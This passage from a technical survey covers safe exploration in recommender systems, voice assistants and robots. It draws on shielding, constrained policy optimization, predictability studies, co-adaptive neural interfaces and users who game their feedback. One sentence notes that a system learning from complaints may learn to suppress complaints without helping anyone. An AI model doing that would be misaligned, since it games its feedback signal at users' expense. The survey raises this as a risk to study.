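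Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, with the average of all ratings as the threshold. They used other people's ratings to work out which films were similar. For one user, SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given five stars, and suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*. The user had rated all four above the threshold, but had rated the fourth film suggested by an ordinary UCB method below it. Across all users, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe suggestion. However, it could only choose among films the user had already rated, and the ratings were fixed, so a bad suggestion couldn't put the user in a worse mood for the next one.

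The fixed ratings also don't show that SafeOpt's guarantee fails when the user suddenly changes, which is the method's main weakness for feedback-triggered exploration. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains that the method requires that the safe set never shrinks. If the person's comfort drops by 3 points at every strength, comfort at strength 30 is only 4.5, but the robot still treats that strength as safe.

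In *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) let the safe set shrink. At every step, their algorithm widens each range by the most that rewards could have changed in one step. If comfort changes by at most 0.2 per step, ℓ at strength 30 falls from 7.0 to 5.0 after ten steps without a new test, and the old results no longer show that any strength is safe. In a simulated gas-compressor station, the algorithm's safe sets had 73.9% fewer violations than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the settings that were actually safe, and regret was 74.9% higher.

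This suits a user whose comfort changes slowly. If comfort can drop by 3 points in a single step, the algorithm has to lower ℓ from 7.0 to 4.0 immediately. The safe set is then empty and the algorithm stops. Extending SafeOpt's guarantee to sudden changes may therefore rule out exploration altogether.

### Blocking forbidden actions

A shield is a program that checks each action against written rules before the system carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that can either give the learner a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the learner chooses it. If the learner ranks its options, the shield takes the highest-ranked one that the rules allow.

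The shield has to account for what an action could lead to later. In the paper's example, a water tank must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, between 0 and 1 litres per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 the tank could reach 100 before the valve could close again. To find such limits, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game against an environment that makes the worst moves its model allows. The shield blocks every action after which the environment could force a violation and allows all others.

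This guarantee holds however the system learns and however randomly it acts, even at ε = 1, so a shield is particularly useful when a trigger might raise ε. But the guarantee requires rules that a program can check and a model that covers everything the environment might do. If water can actually flow in at 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can make the tank overflow. The shield must also stay in place after training, because the system may not have learned to avoid the actions the shield blocks.

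Some rules protect users even after their wishes change. "Never place an order without confirmation" works whatever the user currently likes. But suppose the designer set a limit of two suggestions an hour because this user used to tolerate two. The system will still obey that limit, but this won't help if the user now wants none.

If an action is too risky to try at random but too useful to forbid, the system can ask a person first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that there may be too many such actions for people to check, or that the system may need to act too fast. People may also stop paying attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) attributes two accidents with automated cars mainly to how people engaged with the safety features, not to how the features worked.

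Shields are still rarely used, even in research on learning systems, according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which provides software to make them easier to add. Newer shields can learn part of their model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of each outcome while the system runs, but assumes that these probabilities don't change. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers hidden changes in how the environment behaves. It consistently reduced violations, but only in simulation and with the help of data from before deployment.

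### Limiting the average cost

Some harms are acceptable in small amounts. An assistant that never interrupted anyone would be useless, but one that interrupts constantly is unbearable. Constrained learning assigns a cost to such events and limits the expected total. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) requires that

E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

where Cₜ is the cost at step t, d is the limit, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight. At γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 100, so d = 1 allows an average cost of 0.01 per step. The system maximises reward within this limit. In García and Fernández's terms, this changes the objective, but it also restrains exploration if the random actions count towards the cost.

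The system needs a sample of its own recent behaviour and a way to measure the cost. It then changes its policy in small steps. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) gives the test for each step: the current policy's expected cost plus the estimated change in cost must not exceed the limit, d. The test relies on estimates, so the new policy may still exceed the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the method's guarantee as a bound on how large the violation can be at each update.

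Like regret, expected cost doesn't measure who bears the losses, and feedback-triggered exploration concentrates them on people who are already unhappy. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists stricter alternatives, including limits at every step, limits on the probability of a violation and limits on the worst cases. For example, the overall average is 1 complaint per user whether every user complains once or one user in a hundred complains 100 times and the rest never do, but the average for the worst-off 1% is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

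Rare disasters can also fit within the limit. If leaving a door unlocked has a cost of 50,000 units and happens once in 10 million actions, it adds 0.005 units to the average cost per action, half of what the example allows. A constraint on expected cost therefore doesn't replace a list of forbidden actions.

After a user changes suddenly, the system's estimate of the current cost is out of date, so it may exceed the limit until it has collected new data. In tests reported in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), fixed constraints reduced violations but remained vulnerable to large changes in conditions. Constraints that adapted to current and predicted conditions led to the fewest violations.

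### Tightening the limits when conditions change

Some of the latest research on changing conditions does the opposite of feedback-triggered exploration and allows fewer actions when it expects trouble. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, compares the change that a system forecasts with the changes from which it has recovered safely before. If ρ is the ratio of the two, the highest risk an action may have is

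τ = τ₀ − λ × max(0, ρ − 1)

where τ₀ is the normal limit and λ sets how sharply it tightens. With τ₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, a forecast change twice as large as the system can handle lowers the limit to 0.3. The system then rejects an action with a risk of 0.4 that it would normally have allowed.

In simulated motorway merging, the full method reduced the rate of safety violations in the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic from 0.069 to 0.044. But traffic changed every two steps on average, so each of these periods contained hundreds of further changes. The result therefore shows that the method helps when conditions change constantly, but doesn't show that it speeds up recovery from a single change. Tomashevskiy also doesn't fully report how well the cars performed their task, so it is unclear how much the extra caution reduced their performance.

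Forecasting is harder with people. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) says that designers must know what kind of change to expect or be able to detect it. In its example, a study moves to another hospital, and the researchers can adjust because they see that the patients' ages are different. A voice assistant might similarly detect that a child has started using it, but it has no such clue when the same adult gets tired of its jokes.

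A system that can't foresee a change can still respond safely once it detects one. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2024), in *Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters*, use a trigger that fires when results differ significantly from what the system's model predicts. The quadcopter then returns to a safe backup controller before it explores again. They tested the method on real quadcopters and in simulation. Li and colleagues object that such a trigger may not fire reliably during a change. For a system with users, the backup, like any baseline policy, must also still be acceptable after their wishes change.

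*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) describes a controller that does explore in response to trouble. It normally uses only actions that its model shows to be safe. When it is about to run out of such actions, it starts exploring to improve the model. The system is still some distance from the edge of the safe set at that point, which leaves enough time to learn, and the paper proves that the system then stays safe with high probability. The controller explores deliberately, as UCB does. A similar method for users would start exploring while satisfaction was still well above the level at which people leave.

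### Limits in voice and chat assistants

Companies that run assistants have limited exploration in simpler ways. Facebook's framework from 2018 explores only the settings that engineers have registered and returns everything else unchanged, so engineers can easily switch exploration off. Liu and colleagues also modified UCB to penalise results below a target more than results above it. With a target click rate of 0.11 and a penalty factor of 2, an option with a rate of 0.09 loses 0.04 points, and one with a rate of 0.13 loses 0.01. Their published tests measure how well the system found the right option, but not how many bad experiences users had while it searched.

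Amazon's researchers set separate limits for different kinds of request. When someone speaks to Alexa, the system has to decide which of thousands of skills, or small applications, should respond. It learns this from measures of customer satisfaction. Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, count any departure from the current policy as exploration, whether or not it is random. If the current policy sends a request to a music skill 90% of the time and to a video skill 10% of the time, and the new policy changes this to 70% and 30%, the two policies agree 80% of the time. Engineers set the permitted range of agreement for each kind of request, as in this configuration:

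| Kind of request | Required agreement with the current policy |
|---|---|
| Shopping, home automation, notifications | 99–100% |
| Music | 90–97% |
| Knowledge | 80–95% |
| Everything else | 98–100% |

The upper limits for music and knowledge force the system to explore at least a little. During training, the method penalizes the system whenever it leaves the permitted range and automatically adjusts the size of the penalty. On recorded data with these limits, the method reduced violations by 90% compared with unconstrained learning. The reduction was only 78% when each kind of request counted equally, which suggests that the less common kinds got less protection.

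Kachuee and Lee then ran a live test with a limit of 99% for all requests. They compared their method with an earlier one that randomly switched between copying the current policy and using the new one. Each method ran for a week with about 6 million customers, half of them in a control group. The new method agreed with the current policy 99.11% of the time, against 98.13% for the earlier one, and had 38% fewer violations. Despite this tighter control, it also raised the satisfaction-based reward by 0.19%, while the earlier method made no significant difference.

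These limits account for a wrong purchase being worse than a wrong song, but they don't rule out any particular action. With 99% agreement, the system can still depart from the current policy on about 10,000 of a million shopping requests, and the limit itself doesn't prevent any of those decisions from being a serious mistake. Like Conservative UCB, the limits also assume that the baseline, here the current policy, is still good after a customer's wishes change.

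## Keeping the system predictable for its user

A system can stay within strict safety limits and still be confusing. If a voice assistant answers the same morning request with a different playlist each day, nobody comes to harm, but the user can't rely on it. Predictability is how well a user can foresee the system's next action from what the user knows. Entropy measures the lack of it:

H(A | U) = −Σᵤ P(u) Σₐ P(a | u) log₂ P(a | u)

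Here a is a possible next action and u is what the user knows beforehand. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Take an ε-greedy system with five actions and a user who knows both its usual choice and its exploration rate:

| ε | Usual action | Each other action | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
| 0.05 | 96% | 1% | 0.32 bits |
| 0.4 | 68% | 8% | 1.54 bits |
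| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2.32 bits |

The result depends heavily on what the user knows. A newcomer who doesn't know which action the system prefers faces 2.32 bits of uncertainty even at ε = 0. UCB is deterministic, but its choices may look random because they depend on counts that users don't keep. A system that picks at random but announces its choice before acting leaves the user with no uncertainty about that action.

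Entropy doesn't measure how much the actions differ. In the film example, softmax with β = 20 has an entropy of 0.66 bits and ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 has 0.56, although softmax shows the worst film far less often. If a user only cares that some music is playing, five playlists count as one action and the entropy is zero. A designer should therefore treat two actions as different only if the difference matters to the user.

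Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, build predictability into training. Their system maximises

expected reward − k × entropy rate

where the entropy rate is the average entropy per step over a long run and k sets how much reward the designer will give up for predictability. In several robotics and driving tasks, the method produced much more predictable behaviour with near-optimal reward. However, "predictable" here means easy for a standard algorithm to forecast, which may not mean easy for a person. The quantity the method penalises in training also leaves out the randomness of the system's own choices. If every action always has the same effect, the penalty is zero however randomly the system acts, so this method wouldn't restrain a trigger that raises ε.

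### Foreseeing an action, understanding it and knowing the rule

A user may be able to foresee a system's action, understand its purpose on seeing it, or know the rule behind it, and can do any one without the others. For example, a user who knows that a system uses ε-greedy with ε = 0.4 knows the rule but still can't foresee the next action. Another user may have noticed that the assistant plays jazz on Mondays, and so can foresee it without knowing why.

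*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. A motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. If a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups, the predictable motion goes straight there, while a legible one might first swing out to the right so that an observer can rule out the left-hand cup early. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

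Some departures from the expected motion help an observer understand what a robot intends, but larger ones confuse. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far their algorithm could depart from the expected path. Within that limit, novice users understood the robot's intent better. Beyond it, they were confused and became less confident about what the robot was doing. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, points out that legibility also depends on where the observer is, whereas earlier algorithms assumed an observer who could see everything.

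These departures work because the robot chooses them to convey a goal. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) found that predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort when people and a robot did a physical task together. A robot that draws its movements from a wider bell curve when attention drops would also depart from the expected path, but its departures would convey nothing or suggest a goal it doesn't have. The benefits of legible motion therefore don't justify random motion.

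### Why the timing makes matters worse

A system that acts more randomly when its user is unhappy is least predictable when the user is trying to find out what went wrong. The user changes something, watches what happens and draws a conclusion. Random actions make that conclusion less reliable.

Suppose an assistant with five playlists keeps choosing the wrong one, so the user rephrases the request. The user thinks there is a 50% chance that the new wording will change the assistant's preferred playlist. The assistant then plays a different one. If it chooses at random 5% of the time (ε = 0.05), the probability that the new wording changed its preference is 96%. At ε = 0.4, the probability is 74%, because the assistant would play a different playlist 32% of the time even if its preference had not changed. The user would then need to hear something other than the old playlist three times in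 a row with the new wording to be 96% sure.

That calculation assumes the user knows ε has risen. A user who doesn't know would be 96% sure after one change but wrong about a quarter of the time. The user might then keep using a phrase that does nothing, or stop looking for one that works.

Predictability should not be the only goal, because a system that fails in the same way every time is perfectly predictable. An assistant that always plays the same wrong playlist, for example, has an entropy of zero. Whether such a system is still useful depends on whether the user can work around the failure.

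*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which online workers judged whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin made a recommendation each time. Workers who accepted it earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. They could also have the answer computed, for no gain or loss.

Suppose the adviser, Marvin, is right about 75% of objects. If all the errors concern small circles, a worker who has noticed this can accept the advice on everything else and earn 3 cents per object on average. If the same number of errors occur at random, accepting all the advice loses an average of 1 cent per object, so the worker does best to ignore Marvin, even though it is just as accurate as before.

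Bansal and colleagues found that people understood an adviser better when its errors followed a simple rule and were not random. They removed the worst-performing quarter of workers to exclude spam, which may also have removed some who were honestly confused. Even a regular pattern took time to learn. One worker, whose adviser, Marvin, always failed on small circles, learned first about small red ones and then about small blue ones, and made most of the mistakes in about the first 45 rounds. A system that changed its behaviour during those rounds would have made some of that learning obsolete. Evidence on this point is still limited, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI error.

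The objection is stronger when the user has no alternative, because knowing exactly how the system will fail doesn't help them much. But even then, the system can change without becoming erratic. It can switch to another playlist, tell the user, and keep the new one long enough for both the user and the system to evaluate the result.

### An experiment with a random toolbar

Gajos, Everitt and colleagues measured the effects of predictability and accuracy separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008). They gave 23 people a modified version of Microsoft Word with an extra toolbar of eight buttons. Participants saw a picture of a button and had to find and click it, either in its usual menu or in the extra toolbar.

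The toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons in the predictable version, while its contents changed at random in the other. Gajos and colleagues fixed the sequence of tasks in advance so that the toolbar in each version contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. Each person clicked 60 buttons in each of the four combinations of version and accuracy. Participants gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

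| | Predictable, 70% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 50% | Random, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (seconds) | 177 | 176 | 199 | 196 |
| "In control" | 5.05 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Knew when the toolbar would help | 4.24 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 1.95 |
| "Frustrating" | 2.73 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 4.23 |

In a toolbar study by Gajos and colleagues, randomness made people feel less in control but didn't slow them down. Accuracy affected speed, frustration and how often people used the toolbar. The researchers had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and use, and concluded that a large gain in accuracy may justify a less predictable method.

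This seems to favour exploration, since a period of randomness might make the system more accurate. But exploration lowers both accuracy and predictability during that period. A user would move from something like the table's first column to something like its last, where people took 11% longer and felt much less in control. The experiment kept the random toolbar accurate only because its designers already knew which button each person would need next.

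People also had a fixed alternative, because every button stayed in its usual menu. The results therefore provide little evidence about randomising the only controls a user has. Eleven of the 23 participants called the random toolbar's behaviour random, confusing or otherwise unpredictable, but participants often assumed it was trying to guess what they wanted. Users may look for a purpose in random actions and adjust their behaviour to one that doesn't exist.

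### Robots that explore in front of people

People judge a robot harshly when it leaves its task to explore. Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, showed videos to 264 people in three experiments. A small wheeled robot checked the contents of a box for someone and sometimes looked into another box as well. In the third experiment, 120 people rated its competence from 1 to 5:

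| What the robot did | Competence |
|---|---|
| Checked only the requested box | 4.36 |
| Checked another box without comment | 3.42 |
| Also reported what was in it | 3.53 |
| Said it had been curious | 3.58 |
| Said it had thought the information would be useful | 3.76 |

The best explanation recovered only about a third of the lost competence. Some viewers of an earlier video also began to doubt the robot's main task. One viewer couldn't tell whether the robot was reporting on the box the user had asked about or the other one. As in the playlist example, an extra action made an ordinary one harder to interpret. However, the viewers only watched, and didn't have to wait for the robot or depend on its answer.

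*Curiosity Did Not Kill the Robot* (2019), however, suggests that users may like varied behaviour. It describes a robot that had learned from recordings of people dealing with customers. In live conversations, the robot chose among appropriate actions according to its curiosity about how the customer would respond. Participants found its behaviour more humanlike in its variety, and found the robot more interesting and better overall than one without curiosity.

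The two findings are compatible if people mainly want to foresee whether a robot will do its job. Walker and colleagues' robot was unpredictable in whether it would do its job, whereas the other robot varied how it dealt with the customer. Neither study made a robot explore more because people were unhappy, and someone who has just had a bad experience may like variety less.

### Two learners adjusting to each other

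Users also learn, which gives them another reason to want a steady system. If a cursor lands 10 centimetres to the right of its target, the user might correct for 80% of the error next time while the machine independently corrects for 75%. Either correction alone would have removed most of the error, but together they overshoot by 5.5 centimetres to the left. If both keep correcting by the same percentages, the next errors are 3.0 centimetres to the right and 1.7 to the left. If the machine instead corrects for only 25%, the first overshoot is half a centimetre.

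Engineers face this problem with neural interfaces, which translate signals from muscles or the brain into commands. The part that does the translating is the decoder. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, had 14 people follow a moving target with a cursor that they controlled by tensing their forearm muscles. Sixty-four electrodes picked up the signals. The decoder started with random settings and updated itself about every 20 seconds:

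new decoder = α × old decoder + (1 − α) × best decoder for the last 20 seconds

The fast decoder (α = 0.25) replaced three quarters of its settings in a single update, while the slow one (α = 0.75) took about five updates to replace as much. People tracked the target less accurately with the fast decoder and improved less during each five-minute trial. By Madduri's estimate, they also made smaller changes to how they used their muscles, perhaps because the decoder was changing too fast for them to keep up.

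Neither decoder explored at random after its initial settings, so the experiment shows only that rapid change can interfere with control. Part of the effect may be unrelated to the user's learning, because a slow decoder is also less sensitive to chance fluctuations in muscle activity. The relationship may not be gradual either, since in pilot tests α = 0.25 worsened control, but 0.5 and 0.75 gave similar results.

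The research team published a version of this work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Amy Orsborn, one of the team's leaders, says in Gillam's *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (2026) that designers of such interfaces had previously worked without general principles. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, disputes part of the interpretation. A changing decoder puts the user in different situations, and this alone can change the estimate of the user's strategy. Waggoner constructs one user who never changes and another who keeps changing, and the method gives identical estimates for both.

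Waggoner's criticism weakens the finding that people adapted less to the fast decoder, but not the finding that they tracked the target worse, which Madduri measured directly. It also supports the argument about timing, because if researchers with complete recordings can't separate the user's changes from the machine's, a user who sees only a cursor probably can't either. Waggoner suggests randomly changing the decoder in ways that don't depend on what the user does. Feedback-triggered exploration would make most of its random changes when users were unhappy, so it would mainly show how unhappy users respond.

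Theory doesn't settle whether the machine should adapt at all. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) show in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under their assumptions, a user and decoder that both learn can't do better than the best fixed decoder paired with a user who learns it optimally. But a designer can rarely identify that decoder before meeting the user. Under different assumptions, *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) shows that a user and decoder that learn together can outperform a user learning with a fixed decoder.

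If the machine does adapt, how fast it adapts may not need precise tuning. In simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021), a fairly broad range of speeds worked well for any given user. The designer's choice of how the machine learns also influences what users learn to do. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) tested three learning algorithms in games with people and found that the machine could determine which of several stable outcomes the person and machine reached.

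### Choices for the designer

A system can still explore without leaving its user guessing. Researchers have tested some of the ways to do this more directly than others.

| Choice | Tests with people |
|---|---|
| Announce the change of mode | Walker and colleagues tested explanations given afterwards, but no announcements beforehand |
| Explore between sessions | Indirect evidence from brain interfaces |
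| Keep essential functions fixed | Tested with toolbars and menus |
| Hold one trial behaviour for several turns | A museum robot, described in a later section, used consistent trials |
| Ask the user first | None of the studies above tested this |

Telling the user only that the system is exploring removes just part of the surprise. The surprise of an action is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the user gave it beforehand. If the exploration rate ε has risen to 0.4 but the user still believes it is 0.05, the average surprise is 2.17 bits per action. Announcing the new mode reduces this to 1.54 bits, and naming the action ("I'll try a slower playlist next") reduces it to zero. The announcement may affect how people rate the action, so the system should record which ratings followed one.

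Exploring between sessions keeps the system steady while someone is using it. Walker and colleagues suggest that robots might explore in their downtime, though they didn't test this. A change between sessions can still undo what the user has learned. According to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (2023), completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts learning, but people whose decoder is adjusted occasionally show signs of skill similar to people whose decoder stays fixed. This favours changing one thing between sessions and leaving the rest alone.

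Evidence for keeping functions fixed comes from research on adaptive interfaces. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) compared a split interface, which copies useful buttons to a separate area, with one that moves them within the main interface. Only the split version was significantly better than an interface that didn't adapt. Users complained that the moving version was unstable, but some liked finding a promoted button near its original place. A voice assistant could similarly offer experimental suggestions after its normal answer and leave the commands for lights and alarms unchanged.

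Keeping each trial behaviour for several turns makes exploration more predictable without lowering ε. If a system with ε = 0.4 draws a new action only every five turns, and the user knows this, the average entropy falls from 1.54 to 0.31 bits per turn, about the same as drawing every turn at ε = 0.05. The user gets time to judge the new behaviour, and the system gets five responses to it instead of one. But a bad choice also lasts five turns, so the system should let the user end a trial immediately.

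Asking first avoids that risk, since the user can refuse. It also lets the user say what is wrong, which may make the experiment unnecessary. Frequent questions would themselves annoy the user, so asking works better for occasional trials of noticeable changes than for small variations in every reply. A designer could also let users set how much the system explores, an option tried in recommender systems.

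## Testing how users and outsiders can steer the signal

A system that explores more after complaints lets its users control how randomly it acts, whether or not the designer intended this. Anyone who understands the rule can complain when they want something new and stay quiet when they don't. Researchers call it strategization when users change their feedback to influence what the system does next. Outsiders can do the same with fake feedback. A system that learns from complaints may also learn to stop the complaints without helping anyone.

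### When it pays to complain

The following model is an original illustration, and nobody has tested it on people. A user has just seen something disappointing and decides whether to complain. If the user stays quiet, the system's next action is random with probability 0.05. A complaint raises that to 0.4. If the usual action is worth u to the user and a random one is worth r on average, a complaint changes the expected value of the next action by

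0.35 × (r − u)

With u = 0.6 and r = 0.3, an honest complaint lowers the user's expected value by 0.105, from 0.585 to 0.48, so a dissatisfied user does better to keep quiet. If random actions are instead worth 0.7, perhaps because the user enjoys variety, a complaint raises the expected value by 0.035, so even a satisfied user does better to complain.

The formula compares two kinds of action and leaves out how the user feels. A user who gets 0.2 from the usual action and 0.1 from a random one is much worse off than either of these users, but would still lose by complaining.

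So far the model ignores what the system might learn. Suppose a random action has a probability f of revealing something better, which the system then keeps. If the find is worth g more than the usual action on each of the user's next n actions, the gain from complaining becomes

0.35 × (r − u + f × g × n)

Let one random action in ten reveal something worth 0.2 more:

| Usual action | Random action | Is a good find kept? | Actions still to come | Gain from complaining |
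|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | No | Any number | −0.105 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | No | Any number | +0.035 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | No | Any number | −0.035 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Yes | 10 | −0.035 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Yes | 50 | +0.245 |

Complaining breaks even for a user after 15 actions, or after 45 if the system keeps only one in three of its good finds, which is plausible when it has a single noisy response to judge by. Only users who expect to stay will therefore complain, so a designer who relies on complaints will hear least from the people most at risk of leaving.

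The model overstates the value of complaining for users who stay very long, because a system that explores 5% of the time would make the same discovery without complaints after about 200 actions. It also leaves out other users. If the service shares its discoveries across users, each may prefer to let someone else complain and sit through the random actions.

A designer can reduce how much users lose by being honest if the system responds to complaints with something better than a random action. If a complaint raised the probability of the second-best option, worth 0.5, by the same amount instead, the user would lose 0.035 rather than 0.105.

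### An experiment with a music player

People may not think this far ahead. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, using a purpose-built music player, in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding 28 for technical problems, 50 for failing attention checks and 15 for extreme behaviour.

Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random from a bank of 196, regardless of what participants did, so any difference between groups came from what people believed about the player.

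The researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they also told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest nothing new.

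Both beliefs changed behaviour in the second session:

| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised recommendations, against not promised | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| Told that likes count, against told nothing | +2.9 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Told that listening time counts, against told nothing | −3.0 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

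People told that likes count liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people told that listening time counts. The abstract gives this as a 1.9-fold difference, but the ratio of the two averages is about 1.8.

The quick skips matter most for feedback-triggered exploration. People who expected recommendations skipped more and listened to each song for roughly a fifth less time, although everyone's songs came from the same random draw. Most systems would treat this as dissatisfaction. Announcing "we learn from what you do" could therefore lower a service's satisfaction signal and trigger exploration even when nothing was wrong with its choices.

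Participants in an experiment sometimes do what they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain their results, because people who were told about listening time used fewer likes, even though their instructions didn't mention likes. The promise of recommendations also changed clicks that no instruction mentioned. But that promise may have made people take the task more seriously, and the two manipulations did not reinforce each other, as one might expect them to if people were planning carefully.

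Afterwards, participants answered a survey question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. ChatGPT classified about 47% of the answers as clear strategizing, 28% as no strategizing and 25% as unclear. These figures are rough because the question gave examples of strategizing, which may have prompted people to agree, and because the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

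Two participants had liked a Blink-182 song they didn't enjoy in order to get more rock or punk. Another clicks "like" on YouTube videos they dislike and "dislike" on ones they enjoy, to avoid seeing the same kind of video over and over. Under feedback-triggered exploration, this tactic would work well for a satisfied user, but the system would wrongly record them as very unhappy.

The experiment covered only ten minutes of music, and it told people what the algorithm was tracking, which real services rarely do. It measured average effects, so it can't show how many people strategized. It also didn't test a system that becomes more random after bad feedback. A designer could test this by telling a random half of users that complaints make the system experiment, then comparing how the two halves rate the same actions.

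### Why users hide what they like

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) helps to explain these tactics. It distinguishes a naive user, who responds to each item on its merits, from a strategic one, who considers what the platform will learn from each response. In the paper's main example, a film service assumes that people like horror, comedy or everything. It shows a random film with probability ε and otherwise picks films it expects the user to click.

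Suppose a user would enjoy 80% of the horror films and 20% of the comedies, and the service has equal numbers of each. A naive user clicks on everything they enjoy, including a few comedies, so the service concludes that they like everything. Half the films it shows are then comedies, and the user enjoys 50% of what they see. A strategic user ignores all comedies, even good ones, and the service concludes that they like only horror. Their enjoyment is then

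(1 − ε) × 0.8 + ε × 0.4 = 0.8 − 0.4ε

This comes to 78% at ε = 0.05 and 64% at ε = 0.4, so pretending benefits the user unless the service explores more than three quarters of the time. Exploration weakens the incentive to strategize because pretending affects only the non-random choices. But a trigger adds a new incentive because feedback then controls ε itself.

In this example the service gains too, because the strategic user clicks more often. The harm comes when the service changes its algorithm. The strategic user's record falsely shows no interest in comedies, and the user may start clicking on them under a different algorithm. Cen and colleagues prove that when users are strategic, even a tiny change of algorithm can make predictions from old data badly wrong. The predictions hold up when users are naive and the model of them is sufficiently detailed. Records from before a designer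 switches on a complaint trigger may therefore be a poor guide to how people will complain afterwards. These include the records a service might use to estimate how likely users are to leave after a dislike.

Delaying the response to feedback probably won't solve the problem, since strategic users care about where the system ends up, not how soon it gets there. Cen and colleagues recommend removing the reason to strategize. They call a platform trustworthy if users gain nothing by pretending and do reasonably well by responding naively. The second condition is necessary because a service that showed everyone only films they hate would meet the first. Offering a choice of algorithms can help, and so can giving users a direct way to say what they want. In the film example, a button for "good, but no more like this" would let the horror fan admit to liking a comedy without being shown more of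 them.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) studies a service that shows new users a range of content before settling on what to recommend. In the paper's example, a minority of users like both mainstream and niche content, but they ignore the mainstream content during the trial phase so that the service won't mistake them for the majority. If they like the two kinds equally, they give up about half of what they would have enjoyed in that phase. Showing everyone mainstream content would remove the reason to pretend and leave people almost as well off.

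In a survey of TikTok users by Haupt and colleagues, nearly 60% of respondents said they deliberately shape their feeds. One described watching videos in the "correct" category to the end even when they were uninteresting. Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms promise users that some viewing won't affect their recommendations, like an automatic incognito mode, or choose trial content that both reveals users' tastes and is likely to please them.

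In this model, users distort their behaviour during the trial phase because the service is learning about them then. Feedback-triggered exploration would start a new trial phase whenever a user seemed unhappy. Announcing that phase makes the system more predictable, but it also shows users when their responses have the most effect. A designer who announces exploration should expect more strategic feedback during it, and should tell users what their responses will change.

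Users may also stop responding to protect themselves. In the model of Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, a person's opinion x lies between −1 and 1. Each click moves it to

αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

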